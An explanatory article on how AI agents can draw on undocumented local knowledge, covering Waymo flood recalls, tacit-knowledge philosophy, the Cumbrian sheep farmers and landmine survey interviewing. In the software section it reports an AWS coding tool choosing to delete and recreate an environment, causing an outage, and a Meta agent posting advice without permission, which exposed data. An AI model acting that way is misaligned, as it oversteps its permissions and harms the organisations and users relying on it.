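# How AI agents should seek and weigh undocumented local knowledge from people on site

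## Hazards that people on site know and records omit

AI agents are AI systems that act over several steps with little supervision. Some, such as delivery robots and driverless cars, have bodies, while others work entirely in software, where they change code, databases or settings. Both plan largely from stored information, but there are usually people where they work, who often know of dangers missing from that information, as when a mechanic knows which valve sticks or a resident knows which street floods first. How an agent should obtain such knowledge, and how far it should trust it, is a practical problem in AI safety with roots in older fields, including the study of interviewing, the philosophy of testimony (what people say, taken as a reason to believe it) and decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

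### A vehicle at an old culvert

A driverless delivery vehicle might reach the start of a farm track after two days of rain. The track crosses a stream on an old culvert, a pipe with earth packed over it. The vehicle's map shows the track as open. A farmer working in the next field knows that the edge of the track gives way after rain, having once pulled a trailer out of the stream at that spot.

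Suppose that, before speaking to anyone, the vehicle estimates a 2% chance that the culvert will fail under it, and that this is the right figure for culverts of that age in that weather. A failure would mean a loss of 1,000 units, which covers the vehicle, its load and the recovery. A safe crossing would add no loss, while the detour by road would mean a loss of 10 units in time and energy. The expected loss from crossing is then 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, twice the loss from the detour. The two options break even at a 1% chance of failure, since 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

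So an agent that has estimated the risk well and has nobody to ask should go round. But an agent that takes "open" on the map to mean "safe" will put the chance of failure near zero and cross. An agent that always goes round loses 10 units each time, although 98 out of 100 such culverts would have held. The farmer knows something about this particular culvert, so a short conversation might improve on both policies.

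Some fixed terms will help. The vehicle is the agent. The company that put it to work and answers for it is the deployer. An operator is a person whose job is to run or maintain the site, equipment or system where the agent acts, which here means whoever looks after the track. The farmer does not look after it, has no role in the delivery and has no duty to help, and is therefore a bystander. Operators and bystanders alike become informants once the agent takes their word into account. A record is anything written or stored that the agent can consult, so the term covers a weather feed or an old email as well as the map. The farmer's knowledge is undocumented: someone has it, and no available record contains it. (Some undocumented knowledge is also tacit, meaning that its holder uses it but cannot fully put it into words. The farmer could describe this hazard in a sentence.)

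### Why records miss hazards

Records may omit a hazard simply because nobody had a reason to write it down. A surveyor who maps rural tracks wants to know where they run, not how their edges behave in wet weather, and people who use the tracks already know about the edges and don't need a note. Even when someone wants a hazard recorded, it can take a long time. City of San Antonio's *Mayor Visits Flood Project Sites Across the City* describes a resident who had spent decades trying to draw attention to flooding on her street. Her complaints may well be in a municipal file, but they are of little use to passing vehicles that don't consult it.

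Conditions also change after someone has recorded them. San Antonio has 141 low-water crossings, places where a road dips to the level of a creek. *San Antonio Responds to Widespread Flooding and Ongoing Recovery* (City of San Antonio) reports that after one deadly flood, at least 15 of them showed possible structural damage and two had to stay closed. Any map from the week before would have been out of date at those sites. Roadworks change a road even faster. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes eight incidents involving driverless taxis and closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. California's motor vehicle department complained that the taxis had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers present. Presumably any of those workers could have told a driver that the lane was shut.

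A record may also be wrong, either from the start or because conditions have changed since it was made. This can be worse than a missing entry, because an agent may search further when it finds a blank but tends to stop when it finds a definite entry such as "open".

Finally, people may keep a hazard out of the record because reporting it can cause them trouble. A farmer who tells the council about a weak culvert may have the track closed or be billed for the repair, and a technician who logs a near miss may be reprimanded. This is hard to document from outside, because people who leave out a hazard usually leave out their reason too.

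The remedy depends on which of these reasons applies. A new survey will record conditions that have changed, but it does little about people's fear of speaking up, and an agent that stores every answer under the speaker's name may make that fear worse. The agent cannot tell from the record which reason applies, because a track that an inspector found sound can look the same there as one that nobody checked.

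### Robotaxis in floodwater

Driverless taxis met this problem repeatedly in 2026. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began limited service in San Antonio, Texas, in February. In early April, high water caught one of its cars at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. On the night of 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and proceeded at reduced speed. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Navarro and Clayton (2026), in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, reported no injuries.

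Four days after the accident, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to the filing, the defect was that on higher-speed roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detected a flooded lane that might be impassable. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when the cars could drive by tightening weather rules and changing their maps. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

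The interim remedy was in place when a storm hit Atlanta on 20 May. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Waymo car reached a flooded road there before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo monitors those alerts, along with other inputs, to plan for floods. Rules that depend on a forecast or a map cannot cover flooding that occurs before either shows it. AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, asked how a car would respond to flooding from another cause, such as a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer.

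Waymo had suspended service in six US cities by 25 May, according to *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (Semafor, 2026). Some of this was precautionary. *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (San Mateo Daily Journal, 2026) quotes the company as pausing in Texas because severe weather was forecast. On 18 November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported another pause, after several cars failed to get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

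In San Antonio, the danger was already partly on record. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* notes that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area on 20 April, both tagged "Considerable". The city's fire department also tracks high-water rescues. City of San Antonio's *Flood Awareness Week* (2026) lists the ten most dangerous low-water crossings, and the worst, Old Seguin at Salado Creek, accounted for 46 rescues between 2015 and 2025. But the city released that list on 18 May, four weeks after the accident, and the recall filing does not name the road where the Waymo car entered the water, so we cannot tell from the list whether it was a known trouble spot. People living along the creek probably knew which roads to avoid in heavy rain, but neither the filing nor GovTech's account mentions a resident who knew about this road or tried to warn anyone.

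In San Antonio, the car detected the water, and the main failure was that it slowed down and kept going. An informant might still have helped, because "potentially untraversable" expresses doubt about whether a car can get through, and local people learn that from experience. Many of the crossings on the city's list are only inches deep when a storm begins, but 12 to 18 inches of moving water can carry away most vehicles. Someone who had watched a creek rise before would know that a shallow crossing can become that deep.

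The Atlanta storm is a closer match, on a small scale. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for AJC, was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times, and a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. At the third place, under a bridge, Knudsen saw other cars moving more easily through the left lane, where the water was lower. The Waymo took the right lane and got stuck. Knudsen had useful information that no weather alert contained, but it came from looking out of the window rather than from knowing the road well. Knudsen does not mention whether there was time to warn the car or any way to do so.

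Suspending service is like taking the detour around the culvert every time. A deployer whose vehicles cannot tell a passable road from an impassable one can still keep them safe by keeping them off all doubtful roads. In San Antonio, that meant more than a week without service anywhere in the city. Waymo did the same for the closed lanes in November, taking its cars off freeways altogether until it had a better solution.

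### Software agents and what colleagues know

The same gap occurs in software. An engineering team may know that a database labelled "test" years ago now holds live customer orders. If nobody has corrected the label, an agent assigned to delete test data could delete the database in line with the records, even though anyone on the team could have stopped it by mentioning the orders. The incidents reported below come close to this pattern, but none is confirmed to match it fully.

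After a run of outages on its retail site, Amazon stated that one incident involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance. It did not say in its explanation whether a colleague already knew the page was out of date, so it is unclear whether this was a failure to ask.

The same episode is relevant to the suspicion that people sometimes edit trouble out of records. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, reported that a document for an internal meeting on the outages first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion may have been a correction, since Amazon maintains that AI tools played a part in only one of the cases, or it may have been tact.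 It does not by itself show that anyone feared the consequences of reporting. Still, an agent that read the final version would not learn from it that anyone had raised the concern.

The evidence that staff saw a danger coming is stronger in a case at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder, also drawing on the Financial Times, describes a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let an AI coding tool called Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon rejects this characterisation. Even if the employee is right, the remark came after the outages, and it concerned letting agents fix problems without human intervention, not a specific fact missing from Kiro's files. Still, it suggests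 that people with experience of the system could have warned against the plan if someone had shown it to them first.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes how an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, hoping for advice from colleagues. One colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without permission. Acting on that reply exposed large amounts of company data for more than two hours to engineers who were not authorised to see it, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Asking did not prevent the exposure, because the question was meant for people who knew the system and an AI agent answered it instead.

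The vehicle at the culvert must first decide whether asking a question is worth the delay, given a 2% risk and a detour penalty of only 10 units. It must then choose whom to ask, since the farmer is nearby but whoever maintains the track may know more. It also has to word the question so that the farmer mentions the edge and does not merely agree that the track is open. After getting an answer, it must judge whether to believe it, and then decide whether to cross, go round, or wait and find out more.

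## Undocumented, local and tacit knowledge

The farmer at the culvert can warn the vehicle in one sentence, but other people on site know things they could not explain in an hour. An agent that relies only on questions will therefore miss part of what they know. How much it misses depends on the kind of knowledge, and everyday terms such as "experience" and "local knowledge" cover several kinds without distinguishing them.

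### Three separate properties

Knowledge can be undocumented, local or tacit without being the other two, though people tend to assume the three go together. The farmer's knowledge of the track is undocumented, and it is local because it concerns one track and came from working beside it, but it is hardly tacit.

San Antonio's list of its most dangerous low-water crossings is local knowledge that is documented and easy to state. A technician may have noticed that every pump of a certain make leaks after standing idle for a month. If the technician has never written this down, it is undocumented, but it is true of those pumps everywhere and the technician can explain it in one sentence.

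Riding a bicycle is tacit without being local, and even the rule behind it is on record. Polanyi (1964), in *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, a lecture by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, gives the rule. To correct a lean, the rider must steer into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean, or r ∝ v²/α. At twice the speed, the same lean calls for a curve with four times the radius. Most riders have never heard of this rule and would gain nothing from learning it, because nobody can work out a radius in time to avoid a fall. (Whether the rule and the skill are the same piece of knowledge is a matter of dispute, described below.)

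An agent that confuses these properties will waste effort. If it assumes all local knowledge is undocumented, it will bother residents with questions the city's website answers. If it assumes all undocumented knowledge is tacit, it will never ask the technician about the pumps.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi summarizes tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, we can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Polanyi (1962) explains this in *Tacit Knowing* by distinguishing what a person attends to from the clues the person relies on while doing so. A blind man feeling his way with a stick attends to the objects at its far end and relies on the jerks against his hand. If he turned his attention to the jerks, he would lose track of the objects. People can describe what they attend to, but they often have only a vague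 idea of the clues, or none.

Polanyi's evidence includes a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon anticipated the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked which syllables came before a shock, they named the wrong ones. An agent that tests every warning by asking for a reason might therefore reject a good warning because the person gives a bad reason for it. An experiment on nonsense syllables cannot show how often this happens with experienced workers.

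Whether people recognise something also depends on how they see it. Polanyi recalls that Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice called Gold and recognised him only from a film of him walking. Similarly, a worker who cannot describe a fault may recognise it immediately on seeing it.

People also leave things unsaid for much simpler reasons. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason", since the holder may be keeping a secret or may not realise what the other person needs to know. For example, a farmer may assume that the vehicle's map already shows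 the weak edge. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do but we can't describe how to do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of language or the conventions for cycling in traffic, belongs to a society.

Collins thinks people can in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but not the collective kind, at least "as far as we can foresee". One of his examples is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but someone still has to judge how imperfect a loaf can be, which depends on what the people around will accept.

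Collins wrote this before large language models, which have learned much of ordinary language use from examples without anyone writing out the rules. So a machine can evidently acquire some collective knowledge that nobody has made explicit. But it needs many examples, and few texts describe how the families in one valley treat each other's fields.

The three kinds usually occur together, and they seem alike to someone who lacks them. Collins first encountered this problem in the early 1970s, when he studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. The scientists needed contact with people who already had the knowledge, which made all of it look equally hard to express. Collins later concluded that a lot of it was relational. An agent therefore has reason to try asking first, because a worker never having mentioned something is only weak evidence that they couldn't put it into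 words.

The classification has critics. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that we can explain the same abilities socially without assuming that a collective holds knowledge. The dispute makes little difference to an agent, which would have to learn from the people concerned either way. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, objects that Collins treats relational knowledge as the least interesting kind, although it shows how unclear the border between tacit and explicit knowledge is. Relational knowledge is also the kind an agent has the best chance of obtaining.

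### Hayek and Scott on time, place and practice

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) asks how an economy can use knowledge that is easy to state but scattered among many people, so that no single planner has it all. He argues that "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" gives practically every individual some advantage over everyone else, but that society benefits from it only if the decisions that depend on it are left to that individual or made with their active cooperation. An AI agent that collects answers from people on site and then decides alone resembles Hayek's planner in this respect.

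Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022) reproduces a 1952 passage by Hayek about what a merchant knows. Hayek writes that nobody can acquire such knowledge once and for all, because the circumstances keep changing, and that it may consist of "a technique of ascertaining those circumstances". The farmer may not know what state the culvert is in today but may know how to find out, perhaps by checking how far the water has risen up a certain fence post. An agent can ask people how to find something out as well as what they already know.

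The political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word "metis" for something broader. The Schumacher Center for a New Economics quotes his definition from *Seeing Like a State* as "a wide array of practical skills and acquired intelligence" for responding to a constantly changing natural and human environment. Metis is usually local and often tacit, and Scott is mainly interested in how governments lose it. According to Cato Unbound's summary, a state that wants to govern many people has to simplify local practices and make them "legible". For example, officials who saw forests as timber overlooked the food, medicines and clothing that people also got from them.

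The same loss can occur when an agent records an answer. If it stores the farmer's warning as "track unsafe after rain", it leaves out how much rain and which edge the farmer meant, and the next vehicle will treat a judgement about one wet week as a standing rule.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In a well-documented case, experts ignored such knowledge held by sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on in-depth interviews with the farmers, and *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) follows the case to its end.

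In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl cloud onto upland Britain. Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects as negligible. But on 13 May the agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram in samples of Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

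The three weeks came from a calculation. Lambs excrete about half their caesium every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would fall to 750 after 12 days and to about 450 after 21, as long as it took in no more. Scientists expected the soil to lock up the caesium before new grass could absorb it, because this happens in the lowland clay soils they had studied. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. The grass kept absorbing it, and levels in the sheep that ate the grass stayed high. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

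The missing knowledge about the soil was scientific. Some ecologists told Wynne's team afterwards that they had known about the peat and had told the government at the time, but that its advisers had ignored them. Wynne does not report that the farmers knew about it.

The farmers knew about sheep and grass. Officials advised them to keep lambs a little longer on the cleaner valley pastures so that caesium levels in the lambs could fall. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said that it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another explained that selling twenty lambs leaves more grass for the next twenty, which then fatten faster, whereas keeping them all sacrifices the following year's lambs as well. Farmers who followed the advice found that the levels had not dropped as promised, and they lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

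The clearest test of the farmers' knowledge was an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts on different plots of hillside, fenced sheep in on each plot, and tested them at intervals against sheep on untreated land. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway, but later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given.

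The farmers had learned their expertise by word of mouth and apprenticeship, and none of it was written down. But they could state the point about the fences in a sentence, and they did so without being asked. Wynne argues that it had no effect because each side recognised evidence only in its own style, and the scientists were used to standardised, documented claims. An agent could repeat this mistake by giving weight only to answers that fit a field in its database.

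Restrictions meant to last three weeks lasted 26 years, until 1 June 2012. Nisbet says they initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep across the UK, while Wynne gives a lower figure of over 4,000 farms. By August 1990 the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had fallen by around 90%, but it barely changed over the next decade.

The 26 years were due partly to forecasting error and partly to the authorities keeping the 1986 limit without questioning it. When the food regulator finally estimated the radiation dose to the people most exposed through eating the lamb, the average was less than 0.09 millisieverts a year, compared with the usual reference level of 1 millisievert for long-term exposure.

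Something similar happened in the same county during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* quotes a local person in agriculture who said that officials went up in helicopters to look for half a million sheep that weren't there. It was May, and the officials were using a count made in June two years earlier, when there would have been many more animals on the land. Local people tried to tell them, but "they just wouldn't have it". This is one person's account, but the error is easy to understand, and anyone who knew the farming calendar could have corrected it.

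### Whether know-how is knowledge of facts

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that not all knowledge is knowledge of facts. If he was right, even a patient questioner may not be able to learn everything by asking. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts it, is that nobody could ever begin to act intelligently if doing so always required first considering a proposition, meaning a statement that is true or false. Considering a proposition is itself something that people can do well or badly, so it would require considering another proposition first, and so on without end. A common reply is that people act on facts without first considering them, as when they turn a doorknob.

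Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, hold that knowing how to do something is one form of knowing that something is the case. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* illustrates their account with Hannah, who can ride a bicycle. There is some method that Hannah knows she can use to ride. She must also grasp this fact in a practical way, or "under a practical mode of presentation". This last condition is meant to distinguish Hannah from someone like Sue, who has read lots of books about cycling.

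Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this condition does not solve the problem. It seems possible to know that w is a way to swim and still not know how to swim, and calling Hannah's knowledge "practical" does not adequately explain the difference. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, goes further and argues that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their view seriously.

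This dispute matters less to an agent than one might expect. If Stanley and Williamson are right, an experienced pump operator knows the fact that "this is how a failing bearing sounds". The operator can explain what "this" means only by pointing to the sound, so a written copy of the sentence would not help the agent. If the critics are right, the operator also has an ability that no statement contains. On both views, the agent needs access to the sound, and probably to the operator as well.

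### Locals, scientists and the line between them

In *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge* (1995), the political scientist Arun Agrawal argued against contrasting practical, local indigenous knowledge with abstract, universal science, as writers on development had begun to do when praising indigenous knowledge. He argued that each category varies too much for the contrast to hold, that the two have borrowed from each other for centuries, and that science also depends on the setting in which people practise it.

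The Cumbrian case largely supports Agrawal. The scientists' soil model was itself local knowledge, drawn from lowland clay, and their mistake was to apply it somewhere else. The farmers studied the official contamination maps and made a scientifically sensible request for measurements of the hilltops from before the accident, to test the ministry's claims.

Still, the farmers knew how those sheep would behave behind a fence, and nobody running the bentonite experiment did. They knew because they handled the animals every day, which is a better reason to listen to them than their living nearby. An agent should therefore ask what experience people have with the matter, and should not judge how reliable they are by whether they are local.

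Others warn against romanticising local people. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical review in Times Higher Education, discusses a book of case studies that seemed to be modelled on Wynne's. It notes that the local people in them had great difficulty understanding science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. Wynne's evidence comes largely from interviews with farmers, and he does not count how often they were wrong.

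The farmers' word deserved far more weight on fences and valley grass than on the source of the caesium, which they knew less about. Many suspected Sellafield, a nuclear plant near their farms where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists rejected this, citing the ratio of two forms of caesium, which is about ten to one in material from Sellafield and about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium they had observed came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had good reason to doubt the official certainty, but they weren't necessarily right about how much of the caesium came from Sellafield.

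### Asking, watching and handing over the task

An agent can get some knowledge by asking, some only by watching the person who has it at work, and some only by having that person do or supervise the task. Tsoukas (2002) argues that we cannot "capture" or "convert" tacit knowledge and can only display it in what we do, which would rule out getting it by asking. This seems too strong for Collins's relational tacit knowledge, which may stay tacit only until somebody asks, but it fits skills better. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* likewise describes apprenticeship as far more effective than instruction for the parts of a skill that nobody can specify.

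At the culvert, the vehicle can learn most of what it needs by asking the farmer. The farmer knows that the edge gives way, can say so, and may not have mentioned it only because it seems obvious. But the farmer may reply that the edge goes "after a good soaking", and someone may have to look at the ground to judge whether two days of rain amount to that. The farmer has the skill to judge this, and the vehicle, which lacks it, needs only the farmer's conclusion. The vehicle could show the farmer a live picture of the edge or, better, ask the farmer to walk over and look.

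A harder case is a pumping station run by a software agent, where an operator walking past remarks that a pump "sounds wrong". If the agent asks what is wrong with the sound, the operator may say "rougher than usual", which is little help, or may confidently guess the wrong cause. Polanyi compares skills like the operator's to medical percussion, in which a doctor taps a patient's body and judges by both touch and hearing.

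Over several months, the agent could record the pump, note each time the operator objects, and compare the recordings with what mechanics later find. It might then learn to detect the fault itself, just as motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. On the first day, though, the agent has only one remark and no recordings. The operator may also be relying on vibration in the floor, which a microphone could miss. For now, the agent should ask the operator to listen again and decide whether the pump should keep running.

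The third case is an unspoken rule about whose land people may cross. Suppose the vehicle turns back from the culvert and finds a shorter way round through two fields, both with open gates and marked on the map as passable. Everyone in the valley drives freely through the first field, but because of a quarrel that the older residents remember, they stay out of the second during lambing and call at the house before crossing it at any other time.

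A neighbour could explain this if the vehicle asked, so part of the rule is relational. But the neighbour could not answer every question about exceptions in advance, such as whether delivering medicine would excuse the trip or whether a machine counts as a visitor. Watching the fields would not teach the vehicle the rule either, because an empty field looks the same whether people avoid it out of courtesy or because it is boggy. Someone who belongs to the valley would have to approve the route or ride along, and answer such questions as they come up.

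## How landmine surveyors ask villagers about hidden hazards

Organisations that clear landmines have dealt with the delivery vehicle's problem for decades. Mines are hidden, the armies that laid them may have left poor records or none, and people living nearby often know which fields to avoid. A small team usually visits to ask them before anyone goes in with a detector. Deminers call this non-technical survey. UNMAS's *Land Release* (2009), the United Nations standard for deciding which land people can safely use, defines it as collecting and analysing data about explosive hazards, "without the use of technical interventions", to establish where they are and are not.

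Surveyors ask villagers about hidden hazards mainly because it costs less than searching the ground. Sri Lanka's national standard, SLNMAC's *SLNMAS 04.10* (2024), calls non-technical survey, which includes these interviews, cheap in comparison with physical investigation and clearance. *Mine Action* (2005), a review by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), described clearance as dangerous, labour-intensive and slow, and reported little success in developing a detector that could find minefields from a distance. Surveyors can now use drones with cameras and heat sensors, but they still rely heavily on residents.

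### From the desk study to the signed record

GICHD's *A Guide to Non-Technical Survey* (2019) describes the method in eight steps, the first and last of which take place in an office. The team first collects accident reports, earlier surveys, maps, satellite images and any minefield records the armies kept. In some countries, local newspapers have covered mine accidents that nobody reported elsewhere. This desk study can make a visit unnecessary, for instance when the coordinates of a suspected minefield are several kilometres out to sea.

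The desk study can also include interviews. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, which covers improvised bombs, suggests questioning people by telephone or social media, including residents who fled and are waiting to return, and workers who went in early to repair infrastructure. Lebanon's surveyors also start with historical records and then interview residents, according to the national standard, LMAC's *Non-Technical Survey (NTS)* (2023).

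On arrival, the survey team visits the head of the community, explains its purpose and asks permission to work. It then meets as many residents as possible to find out who knows about hazards and roughly where the hazards are. Residents may draw a map of where they grow crops, graze animals, hunt, and fetch water and firewood, which the team can compare with earlier reports of mines.

However, GICHD warns that once leaders have spoken at a public meeting, people with less standing are often unwilling to contradict them. Surveyors therefore talk separately to households, women and children where necessary, work in teams of both sexes, and choose times and places that don't exclude people because of their work. This is fairer, and it also improves the information, because people who collect firewood go to different places from people who plough and so come across different hazards.

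GICHD's *A Study of the Role of Survey in Mine Action* (2006) traces mine surveys partly to rapid rural appraisal, a set of quick methods for learning from villagers that development workers devised in the early 1980s. They dismissed typical field visits as "development tourism", which favoured the views of officials and male leaders who lived near tarmac roads and were available in office hours. A delivery vehicle has a similar bias because it meets only people near its route when it passes.

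After the meetings, informants show the team the places they have described, but from a distance. Nobody on the team should enter land that may be mined, and an informant who leads the way must stop well short of it and point. This keeps everyone safe, but LMAC's *Technical Survey (TS)* (2020) notes that surveyors who are not equipped to enter can rarely describe the hazards reliably and in detail. Likewise, if the vehicle at the culvert asks the farmer to check the edge, it should ask the farmer to stay on firm ground.

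The team then compares everything it has collected and writes its report. It records each informant's name, contact details, sex and age so that a reviewer can check whether the team reached all groups and can ask informants further questions. Community representatives sign the forms to show that they agree. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), an advisory note that GICHD compiled for the United Nations, adds that people must understand what they are signing, and that someone should explain the document to those who cannot read. Senior staff check the report before it goes into a database, and an authority keeps the raw notes in case anyone later questions the decision.

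### Eyewitnesses and hearsay

Surveyors sort evidence by how closely it is connected with the hazard. Direct evidence is first-hand and strongly indicates that explosives are present, so surveyors generally map the place as a "confirmed hazardous area", where clearance can start. Indirect evidence is second-hand or circumstantial, and they generally map the place as a "suspected hazardous area", which needs more investigation.

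A soldier who laid the mines, a woodcutter who saw one and a survivor of an explosion are all first-hand sources. A second-hand source neither helped lay the mines nor saw anyone lay them. Someone who repeats what another person said, perhaps that there was once an accident somewhere in the area, is even further from the facts. The farmer who pulled a trailer out of the stream at the culvert is a first-hand source. A neighbour who has only heard that someone lost a trailer along there probably could not tell the vehicle which edge to avoid.

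The same classification covers objects and documents. According to GICHD, International Mine Action Standard 08.10, the standard for these surveys, counts craters, mine signs and explosions set off by animals as direct evidence. It counts trenches, unused farmland and accidents at an unknown spot as indirect evidence. A minefield record is indirect evidence while its reliability is in doubt, but becomes direct evidence once clearance elsewhere has shown that such records are accurate.

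Standards differ on how to classify eyewitness reports. UNMAS lists verbal reports from residents and former combatants as indirect evidence, without separating people who saw mines from people who heard about them. Standard 08.10, as GICHD presents it, counts residents who have seen explosives and soldiers who laid them as direct sources. A woodcutter's sighting could therefore lead to further investigation under the UNMAS standard but to clearance under Standard 08.10. Standard 08.10 makes better use of the woodcutter's knowledge, but only if the surveyor asks whether the woodcutter saw the mine or heard about it.

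Eyewitnesses can also misinterpret what they see. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* illustrates this with a fictional country based on field experience. From a safe distance, surveyors working with informants saw what they took to be mines, and recorded a confirmed hazardous area. Deminers then cut lanes to the objects and found empty casings. The surveyors went on to look for new informants who knew first-hand how fighters had used the area.

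Surveyors also check that informants live in the area and have been there long enough to know it. After fighting in a city, however, displaced people may know more about the streets they left than about those where they live now, so the best informant on a neighbourhood may live elsewhere in the city. Many organisations also tell their teams to seek out current or former combatants.

### Comparing what people say with what they do

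An informant may say that nobody uses a certain road because of mines, when the surveyor can see tyre tracks and footprints on it. GICHD advises putting little confidence in the informant or the information, but also checking which road or path the informant means, because the surveyor may be looking at the wrong one.

Some informants stand to gain from a false report. A landowner may say that a field is mined because they believe clearance will raise its value. Crops or grazing animals on the field give the team reason to doubt the claim, and in any case the team should find out whether others in the community believe it. A sample rule in *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* requires two other witnesses to support a report and sign their names before the land becomes a suspected area. Two neighbours who had heard about the mines from the landowner could satisfy this rule without adding any information,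 so the surveyor also needs to ask where they heard it.

How people use land can mislead surveyors about whether it is mined. An unused field with good soil counts as indirect evidence of mines, but UNMAS also holds that fear alone is not evidence. If villagers avoid the field only because they are afraid, the empty field adds nothing to what they have already said. Land that people do use may still be mined. For example, footprints are poor evidence that a field is free of anti-vehicle mines, because these usually need much more than a person's weight to set them off.

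Fresh tractor tracks across the culvert would not refute the farmer's warning about the edge, and would support it if they all kept well away from that edge.

### Removing a warning from the map

Adding a warning to a map is easier than removing one. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' Monitor (2010) reported that surveys had greatly overestimated the size of suspected areas and wrongly identified others, so deminers spent time on land with no mines. Under three standards that the United Nations issued in June 2009, surveyors first check for evidence of contamination. If they find none, they can cancel the area, which removes it from the national database.

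Each country sets its own criteria for this. Some require farmers to have ploughed the land at least three times since the last evidence of a mine, and others require three years of ploughing with nothing found. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* gives several examples of possible rules:

- Farmers have cultivated the land for three years to a depth of 10 centimetres, and at least two informants besides the landowner confirm this.
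- People and vehicles have used the land moderately or heavily for several months.
- Builders have worked there for three months, down to one metre, without an accident.

The depths matter because a plough tests only the soil it reaches.

According to GICHD, a lack of evidence justifies cancelling a suspected area only if the team's efforts could reasonably have found contamination had there been any. Years of ploughing may meet that test for shallow mines, but talking to someone who moved in last month does not. UNMAS says surveyors should not treat land as suspected by default just because it is inaccessible or they have little information about it. It also forbids cancelling a suspected area merely because it causes the community little trouble.

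GICHD wants surveyors to document "no hazard" findings as strictly as hazard findings. They must show what they learned and how they cross-checked it, and several senior people must endorse the cancellation of a recorded hazard. If the database never listed the land as hazardous, there is nothing to cancel, but the team still records that it surveyed the place and found no evidence of a hazard. Database users can then tell checked places from unchecked ones, which they could not do with the vehicle's map.

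Such records also help when something goes wrong. In the same fictional country, someone finds a mine near a village where deminers have worked. The deminers' reports give the exact boundaries of their work and show that the mine lay outside them. The national authority therefore clears the deminers of blame and reviews its criteria for cancelling land.

### Learning from clearance results

When deminers search an area, they find out whether the informants were right. GICHD wants these results to reach the surveyors even if the two groups work for different organisations. The surveyors can then compare the explosives and boundaries found with what people told them, and over many sites they learn which kinds of source tend to be accurate. If deminers found mines at 30 of 40 sites reported by former soldiers, for example, but at only 5 of 50 sites known from rumours, the surveyors would try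 harder to find former soldiers. (An agent could turn such counts into probabilities with Bayes' theorem, discussed below.) GICHD recommends reviewing the classification regularly and basing it on experience in the country or region.

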